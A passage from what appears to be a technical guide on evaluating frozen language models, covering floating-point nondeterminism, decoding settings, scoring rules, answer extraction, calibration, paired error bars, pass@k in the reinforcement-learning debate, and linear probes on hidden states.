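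An experiment reported as "FP32" may not have used FP32 throughout. Modern NVIDIA GPUs can do FP32 multiplications in a faster format called TF32, which keeps only 10 bits of the fraction. When Cooper and colleagues allowed TF32 in their code, the error relative to 64-bit arithmetic rose more than a hundredfold. PyTorch, the library that runs most of these models, has a setting to turn TF32 off, but the setting had no effect on code written in Triton, a separate language for GPU programs.

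Quantisation, typically to 8 or 4 bits per weight, lets a larger model fit on the same GPU. It is the right choice when the study is about the compressed model that people run. Otherwise, a smaller model at full precision is better than a larger one that quantisation has changed in unknown ways. Hugging Face's page for Qwen3.5-2B lists 45 quantised versions, so "a 4-bit Qwen3.5-2B" doesn't identify a specific model.

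Quantisation error is also easy to miss because the software rounds each weight once, and every run then uses the same rounded weights. Two groups can therefore reproduce each other's results exactly from a 4-bit file and both be wrong about the original model. The only way to check is to run part of the experiment on the unquantised model.

### Decoding settings

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It needs only one run per question and makes it easy to compare a model before and after an intervention. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires several runs but shows the range of answers that users would see.

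A temperature T divides each logit by T before the softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. Top-k limits the choice to the k likeliest tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A presence penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared by a fixed amount. Qwen recommends a penalty of 2.0 for Qwen3.5-2B on text tasks without thinking. At temperature 1, this divides the odds of reusing a given token, relative to a new one, by e², or about 7.4. Measurements of repetition with this setting therefore largely reflect the penalty. Anyone who reads the probabilities as a property of the model should switch it off.

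Writing "we used the recommended settings" isn't precise enough, because Qwen's page lists two different sets for Qwen3.5-9B on reasoning tasks without thinking. One is top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and a penalty of 1.5. The other, further down the page, is top-p 1.0, top-k 40 and a penalty of 2.0.

### Why greedy decoding can give two answers

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but the same prompt often produces different answers because a computer rounds after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

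(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: 1.0016 rounds to 1, and then 1.0027 rounds to 1

The dot products inside a model can add up thousands of terms. A GPU splits the terms into groups, sums the groups in parallel and combines the partial sums. The software chooses the grouping for speed, based on the type of GPU and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Changing either one can therefore change how the sums are rounded, which can change a logit slightly.

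This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the model generated the rest of the text from a different beginning.

In a September 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that results from a shared service vary between runs mainly because the number of users keeps changing, and with it the batch size. The article disputed the common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, arguing that a typical run of a language model contains few or no operations that depend on which core finishes first. Researchers who use their own machine can control the batch size.

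Cooper and colleagues worked out how often the differences matter. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ the amount by which another GPU shifts that gap. The token changes only if the shift is larger than g and in the right direction. For small x, the probability that g is below x is roughly ρx, and ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17 in the models they tested. The chance p of a change at one token, and the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere, are then roughly

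p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

P(answer changes) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The median shift in BF16 was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, p is about 0.003, so a 300-token answer has a 61% chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer has a 96% chance. FP32 arithmetic reduces the shift to about 0.00003 and the chance for 1,000 tokens to about 0.15%. These are rough estimates from medians. The full calculation, which uses the whole distribution of shifts, overestimated the measured rate by a median factor of 1.5.

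Much of the problem therefore comes from long answers, and reasoning models write the longest. Studies that only read probabilities or hidden states from a fixed prompt are much easier to repeat, because they generate no text that could diverge. Small differences remain, however. Yuan and colleagues found that in BF16 the probability of the top token varied between configurations with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

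### Twelve hardware configurations

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They kept the prompts and weights the same across all 12 configurations. The first three columns of figures below give the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24, in percentage points. The fourth gives the same measure for MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the last gives the share of MATH500 problems whose answer text changed.

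| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500 texts changed, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 77.6% |

Most texts changed, but accuracy on MATH500 moved by only about a point, since many changes replace one harmless word with another and others cancel out. AIME'24 looks much worse partly because it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The figures for the two ordinary instruct models also look better than they should, because both models solve so few of these problems that their scores can't vary much.

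The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's summary is a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, so the gap between the best and worst scores is larger. On the six A100 configurations, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 36.7% and 53.3% in BF16, a range of 16.7 points, or five problems, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Scores varied more on the L40S. With four of these GPUs, the three batch sizes gave a standard deviation of 13.47 points, which is possible only if the highest and lowest scores were at least 23 points apart. A new prompting method could appear to add more than 16 points to this model's score simply because someone tested it on four A100s instead of two and with a different batch size.

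Sampling several answers per problem and averaging them reduced the standard deviation across the same six A100 configurations from 5.4 points with greedy decoding to 1.7 with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 with 64. Neither approach removes the separate uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

A perfectly repeatable score can still be unrepresentative. With greedy decoding in FP32, this model scored 43.3% on all six configurations, but it averaged about 54% when it sampled 64 answers per problem. Exact repetition helps with finding bugs and comparing single runs with and without an intervention, while the average is more useful for claims about accuracy.

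### What exact repetition costs

The easiest remedy is to use one GPU, fixed software and the same prompts in the same batches. Cooper and colleagues note that a single device normally repeats its results under these conditions. Server programs such as vLLM can make results vary by grouping prompts differently from run to run. In ten of the twelve pairings of model and test, 6% to 25% of comparisons between repeat BF16 runs on one GPU showed a difference.

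That remedy doesn't help a second group with a different GPU. For that case, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on three GPU types, at most 0.51% of answers differed. Their method, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the computation. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast and gave identical text in eleven of the twelve pairings. In the twelfth, one answer changed because of a tie at a single token, which they traced to the attention code that ReproFuse doesn't control.

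Other methods keep results repeatable when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab published code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and got 1,000 identical runs from a Qwen3 model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% with this code, reduced to 34.35% after the SGLang server team improved it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop in throughput when a single request forces a whole batch to use such code. Its method generates text at full speed, checks it against a fixed-order calculation and goes back wherever the two differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape so that most of the computation can use the faster standard code.

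*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to get identical results on different numbers of GPUs. Most of these systems are for companies that serve many users or train models with reinforcement learning. For a small model on one GPU, fixed batches are usually enough, though FP32 is also needed if others have to reproduce the text on different hardware.

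### Settings to report

- The full name and commit hash of each model, and whether it is a base or instruct version.
- The thinking mode or effort level, the output limit, and how many responses reached it.
- The complete formatted prompt, including any system message and date.
- The number format of the weights and of the arithmetic, and the exact file or method for any quantisation.
- Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, random seeds and the number of answers per question.
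- The type and number of GPUs, the batch size, and the versions of the software.

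## Measuring what the model says and how likely it finds it

The simplest measurements on a frozen model use only the text it generates and the probabilities it gives to tokens. These measurements also need a scoring rule, and two reasonable rules can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

### Log-likelihood, length and perplexity

A model that gives a probability to every possible next token also gives one to any complete answer. To find it, a researcher appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Software adds logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers soon become too small to store:

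log p(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The sum is the sequence log-likelihood, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer.

Each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. If one option is a single token with probability 0.2 and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the sums are −1.61 and −2.19, so the short option wins. Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does for its mathematics questions. The long option then scores −0.73 and wins. This can overcorrect, because the later pieces of a long word are nearly certain given the first, and they pull the average up. A third rule, called PMI, subtracts the option's log-likelihood without the question, so that a common phrase doesn't win just for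 being common.

Perplexity is the same average with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens. The long option has a perplexity of about 2.1, as if the model had split its probability evenly between roughly two tokens at each step. Qwen and Llama split text into different tokens, so their perplexities on the same passage are not directly comparable.

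### One question about a radiator

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The question is which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The prompt lists them as A to D and ends with "Answer:", and the score depends on which letter has the highest probability. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini correctly picks A, but it still picks A when the options are rotated so that heat becomes B, C or D.

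The probabilities are more informative than the picks. In the three rotated orders, heat gets 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability shared among the options, and the option at A gets the rest. Averaged over all four orders, heat has the highest probability, at least 36%, while no other option can exceed 30%. The model therefore favours the right answer, but a test with one fixed order would mark it right or wrong depending on that answer's position.

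Cloze scoring appends each option to the question separately, instead of listing them all in the prompt, and compares their log-likelihoods. The order of the options therefore can't affect the score, but their wording can. If a model puts most of its probability on "thermal energy", which isn't an option, the score depends on the small probabilities it assigns to the four words that are.

In free generation, the model writes an answer and a program looks for the choice in the text. The result can contradict the letter score even when the prompt is identical. Suppose heat is option B and the most probable first tokens are "The" at 80%, "A" at 8% and "B" at 6% (invented numbers). Letter scoring ignores "The" and records A. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and may well continue "answer is B". *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reordering the options changed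 the written answers less than the letter-scored ones in cases where the two methods disagreed.

Written answers are the better measure for a claim about what users will see. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that log-likelihood scoring is more common for base models, partly because they often don't write answers in a format that a program can read.

### Answer order and prompt wording

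Phi-3-mini's bias is mild compared with that of some smaller models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruct models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one test, HaluEval, the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, and the released version always lists the correct one first. With lettered options, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Its cloze score was 47.6%, close to guessing. TinyLlama-1.1B favored the second option, scoring 18.8% and 80.2%.

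Lettered scoring works better than cloze scoring for some models. On ARC-Easy, four of the models, including Llama-3.2-1B and both Qwen2.5 models, scored higher with letters, while three others fell to chance. Rerunning a lettered test with the options reversed is an easy way to find out whether a model can handle the lettered format.

The choice of scoring rule can determine whether an experiment appears to help or harm a model. When Abbas and colleagues compressed SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits, its accuracy on HaluEval changed by +9.8 points under length-normalised cloze scoring and +0.8 under summed cloze scoring. With lettered options, it changed by −13.6 points in the released order and −7.3 when averaged over both orders. Position preference explains only part of this disagreement. Across all the models and tests, the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of 0.10,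 although noise alone would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.77. Averaging over every rotation of the options raised the correlation only to 0.13.

Individual answers can also change a lot while overall accuracy barely changes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on law-school admission questions changed whether small models answered correctly on 25% to 30% of items. After shuffling, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B missed 130 of 1,037 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 129 it had previously missed, so its accuracy only moved from 63.2% to 63.1%. The accuracy figure is reliable here, but a list of the questions this model can answer would not be.

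Changing the wording usually changes the total. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct by about 6 to 10 points, though some of that drop may come from paraphrases that made a question harder or less clear. Formatting alone can have a larger effect. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. It also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrases changed which model did best. The 76-point gap is an extreme case, but it is a good reason to test several wordings and report the spread. It is unfair to compare one model using its best wording with another using the default.

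### Finding the answer in the text

A program that grades written answers typically searches for a fixed pattern and marks everything else wrong. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often this search came up empty:

| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.6% | 36.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3 3B | 5.2% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

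The extractor found no answer in almost half of the 3B Llama model's MMLU-Pro responses, so they were marked wrong without being compared with the correct answers. Some of these responses may never have reached an answer, rather than containing one that the extractor missed. Still, a difference in score between this model and Gemma-3 4B would be weak evidence of which one knows more.

Fixing the program that extracts answers from a model's responses can greatly change a result. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the original program could read only 3 of 20 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, because the model had often wrapped the requested data in other formatting. A more tolerant program read all 20.

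Extraction can also create a false effect when an experiment changes how the model writes. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed language, extracted an answer from only 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's ordinary responses to a set of science questions. Compression raised the extraction rate by 39 percentage points, so accuracy appeared to improve partly because more answers could be extracted. The study does not report such gains when the extraction rate for ordinary responses is below 95%, which is a sensible rule to copy.

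Refusals are even harder to detect, because there is no answer letter to look for. The keyword detector in Abbas and colleagues' first evaluation searched the first 200 characters of each response for 30 phrases. It found only a third of the refusals to harmful requests that human annotators had identified. It missed some because one model family wrote curly apostrophes, which didn't match the straight ones in the phrase list, and others because the refusal began after the 200th character. The annotated sample deliberately included extra cases of both kinds. Excluding those extra cases, the detector found 60% of refusals. Correcting the two faults raised the figure for the whole sample to 80%.

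Another option is to drop the answer choices and have a second language model judge whether the response matches a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that these judgements agreed with human grading about as well as humans agree with each other, and that several models changed rank. It also found that models could often pick the right option without seeing the question. The drawback is that the method needs a second model, whose version and prompt must also be recorded.

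### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: among answers to which it gives 70% probability, about 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 are right, and another 100 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right, the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075.

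A low ECE doesn't mean that a model can answer the questions. A model that gives 50% to "yes" every time would be perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Nor does a higher ECE mean that a model has lost ability. When Abbas and colleagues compressed SmolLM2-135M to 4 bits, its ECE on yes-or-no reading questions rose by 0.154, the largest loss in their study. But the model's scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones before or after compression. Its share of "yes" answers had fallen from 58% to 19%, although 62% of the correct answers were "yes". After they removed this shift by adding one constant to the yes-or-no score, the ECE was 0.031 lower than before compression.

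For multiple-choice questions, confidence also has the same problems as the scoring rule used to compute it. Applying softmax to length-normalised log-likelihoods gives numbers that add up to one, but they aren't the model's own probabilities for the options. ECE values computed from these numbers are safer for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different models.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

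A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 62% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) = 0.0217, or about 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 57.7% to 66.3%. Questions that share a reading passage aren't independent, so the true standard error on such tests is usually larger.

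The standard error formula is unreliable on small tests. If a model solves none of 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty, but a model with a true success rate of 9% would also solve none about one time in 17. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Now suppose a second model scores 65% on the same 500 questions. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 3.0 points, and the difference would mean very little. But the models answered the same questions, and many of those were easy or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the models differ. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c the number that only the second did, then

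difference = (c − b) / n

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

With b = 10 and c = 25, the difference is 3 points and its standard error is 1.2. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.017, the probability that 35 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly. With b = 100 and c = 115, the difference is still 3 points but the standard error is 2.9. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two totals alone, so researchers should publish the result for each question.

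*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired standard errors wherever practical. They suit research on frozen models especially well, since most experiments compare one model with itself under two conditions. But pairing can't make up for a very small test. Shuffling raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on 77 official LSAT questions by 11.7 points, gaining 15 questions and losing 6, and p was still 0.078. The effect disappeared on the larger set.

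When many models are compared, some gaps will look real by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

### Counting success over many attempts

A single answer per question can miss solutions that a model finds only occasionally. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, a researcher samples n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

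pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. With 100 answers and 3 correct, pass@1 is 3%, and

pass@10 = 1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.273

or about 27%. For a single problem this is a rough figure. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put pass@10 between 6% and 59%. Averaging over many problems makes the estimate steadier. A user benefits from a high pass@k only if someone or something can pick out the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

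### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Pass@k became central to a dispute about what base models can already do. Developers train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR models with their base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at k = 128.

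Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model reach its existing solutions more often without adding new ones. They also found that the base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's answers, so it could plausibly have written them, but they checked this on only two problems. Small models show a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256, which had little room to improve, went from 97.2% to 97.0%.

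If training only brings out abilities the base model already has, a better sampling method might bring them out too. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling whole answers with probability proportional to p(y | x)^α, with α = 4, which strongly favours answers that are already likely under the base model.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, so it isn't equivalent to power sampling. Suppose the opening "a" leads to one answer with probability 0.44, and "b" leads to two answers with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, power sampling gives the openings weights of 0.44² = 0.194 and 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so it starts with "a" 55% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each opening's total probability instead, giving weights of 0.44² = 0.194 and 0.56² = 0.314, so it starts with "a" only 38% of the time.

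Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method approximates. It generates a block of text, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the model finds the old and new versions. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block, which takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, which accounts for most of the gain. Karan and Du also report beating reinforcement learning by 59.8 points on programming problems with Phi-3.5-mini, but the trained model was a weak baseline, scoring 13.4% compared with the untrained model's 21.3%.

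Later work made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting latency more than tenfold, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times from rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that power sampling gave Qwen3-4B-Base no consistent gain on harder problems, from the AIME contest, when answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the score on 120 of these problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model achieved 90.5% of this gain when it wrote the answers itself but used the trained model's preferred token at the 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed.

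### Lucky guesses and later replies

Given enough attempts, a model that is only guessing can appear able to solve a problem. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Mathematics problems with few plausible answers have the same weakness. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers, on which a base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On a harder version of the set, the base model led at very low values of τ but dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

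In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By that measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with manual checks on some of the hardest problems, so the result depends partly on that judge. The advantage was much less clear on two easier tests.

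Guessing doesn't fully explain the results. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the models rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the base models catch up on programming tasks, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. But *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a trained 7B model kept a lead of about 10 points on programming problems up to k = 1,024.

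By 2026 the dispute had shifted towards how to interpret a falling pass@k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a success rate of 1 in 8 already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on it can't raise pass@256, but can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. A few of these gains may be luck, since a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of yielding no success in 256.

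Limits on response length also make these results harder to interpret. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that most reported cases of a base model overtaking its trained version were not statistically established at typical sample sizes. It tested 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and confirmed the effect for two 1.5B models but found none for two 7B models.

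*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting points, using eight attempts per problem. Under tight token limits, 82% of the change in score came from how often the model finished its answer in time. With enough tokens, the gain came mainly from the trained models being right more often on problems that both could finish. Solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. These starting models were already reasoning models, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary base models.

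Reinforcement learning may add more new ability on other tasks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained model scored slightly below its base model on one group of tool-using tasks when given one attempt per task, but 4 points above it when given 64. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that, with many attempts, training improved a 7B model's results on logic puzzles but not on AIME.

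RLVR seems mostly to make a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already produce, and sometimes to add new ones, depending on the task and the training. For research on an unmodified base model, it matters more that one attempt per question can badly understate what the model can write, and this point is less disputed.

### What a low score shows

A low score, like a run of failed prompts, shows only that the model failed under a particular elicitation, meaning the prompt, scoring rule, decoding settings and number of attempts the researcher used. The model may still have the ability, because a trivial change to these can turn failures into successes. Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin each answer with the word "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Without any change to the weights, its score on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, 35% of the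 gain from reinforcement learning.

A failure is more informative when the report includes the number of attempts and the test settings. If a model fails a problem in all 256 independent attempts, its success rate under those settings is probably below 1.2% (the 95% upper limit). An example of a useful finding is "No success in 256 attempts with three prompt wordings, a 32,000-token limit and 99% of answers readable." High scores can also mislead, because the test questions may have been in the training data.

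## Reading hidden states with linear probes

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed something that could have led to the right one. To look for it, a researcher can record the hidden states and train a linear probe to predict some property from them. If the probe works on new prompts, the property is decodable from the states. But a probe can also score well because it memorised examples, picked up on telltale words or was tested carelessly, and most of the effort in a good probing study goes into ruling out these explanations.

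### How to fit a probe

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and two other models for signs of what a user's request requires. They defined three yes-or-no labels: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. They decided borderline cases by the request's verb, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user obviously plans to book one.

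The next step is to build matched examples, which differ in their labels and as little else as possible. The three labels make eight classes, and the team generated 210 scenarios with one request per class in each, so a scenario's topic doesn't predict the label. But only half of the 1,600 training requests came from these scenarios. The rest came mostly from older benchmarks, where some classes are tied to one benchmark and its style of question.

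The researcher then chooses a token position and one or more layers. Choo and colleagues used the last token of the formatted prompt, because attention lets that position draw on the whole request. Using the last token also helps catch bugs in the code. The chat template ends every prompt with the same token, so that token's vector before the first block is always the same, and a probe trained on it must score at chance if the code is correct. Some studies instead average the states over all tokens, which suits properties spread through a text.

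Extracting the states takes one run per prompt, with no text generated. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1,600 prompts at 32 layers give about 210 million numbers.

Before fitting anything, the researcher splits the examples into training, validation and test sets by topic or template. Choo and colleagues kept all eight requests from a scenario in the same set and reserved five whole domains for testing. Splitting the requests at random would have put near-copies of the test requests into the training data.

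The probe itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training finds the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The sum penalises wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The last term is the regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. It matters because a Llama 3.1 8B state has 4,096 entries and there are only 1,600 training examples. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin, so training accuracy says nothing about the model. Kazei guards against this in another way, by compressing each state to the 16 directions in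 which the states vary most before fitting the probe. Any such compression or rescaling has to use the training data alone.

Finally, the researcher picks a layer using the validation set and tests the probe once on the held-out data. For Llama, Choo and colleagues picked layer 14 for outside information, layer 7 for calculation and layer 16 for changes to the world. On 920 test requests, the three probes were 97.3%, 97.3% and 99.2% accurate, and all three were right on 94.0% of requests. Guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

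### Which layer to use

Many studies probe the last layer by default. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested this choice on nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, using 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. They trained more than 54,000 probes, covering every layer and eight places within each block. They recommend probing at about 60% of the model's depth, but only for the output of the second normalisation step, just before the MLP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

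| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation, 60% depth | Best place found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
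| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Moving the probe to 60% depth but still reading the residual stream changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points. Reading the normalised vector at that depth instead raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average. Probing the residual stream at 60% depth therefore misses most of the benefit.

The 2.4-point gain is probably a little too high, because the team chose both the place and the depth after seeing the test results for these same nine models. The best depth was about 70% for Qwen3 and about 50% for the other two families, and 60% is the average. The probes used states averaged over all of a text's tokens. Normalisation stops a few tokens with very large vectors from dominating such an average, which may be part of why it helped. If so, the gain could be smaller for a probe that uses only the last token.

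The best layer also depends on the property. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect words that mark gender, race, religion or age. In GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two older models, the first or second layer often worked best, and the last layer never did. Kazei's probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B was about to refuse worked best at the last layer. Both results make sense, because a word's identity is easiest to recover before later blocks have mixed it with other information, while a refusal is about to become the next word. A depth of 60% is a reasonable default when there is time for only one layer, but fitting a probe at every layer takes little time once the states are saved.

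### The best of 29 layers

Trying every layer creates a statistical problem. Suppose a property isn't decodable at all, so that a probe at any layer is right half the time on average. With 200 test items, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

Qwen3-1.7B provides 29 hidden states per position. If the 29 scores were independent, the highest would lie about 2.03 standard errors above the average, so a researcher who reported only the best layer could expect

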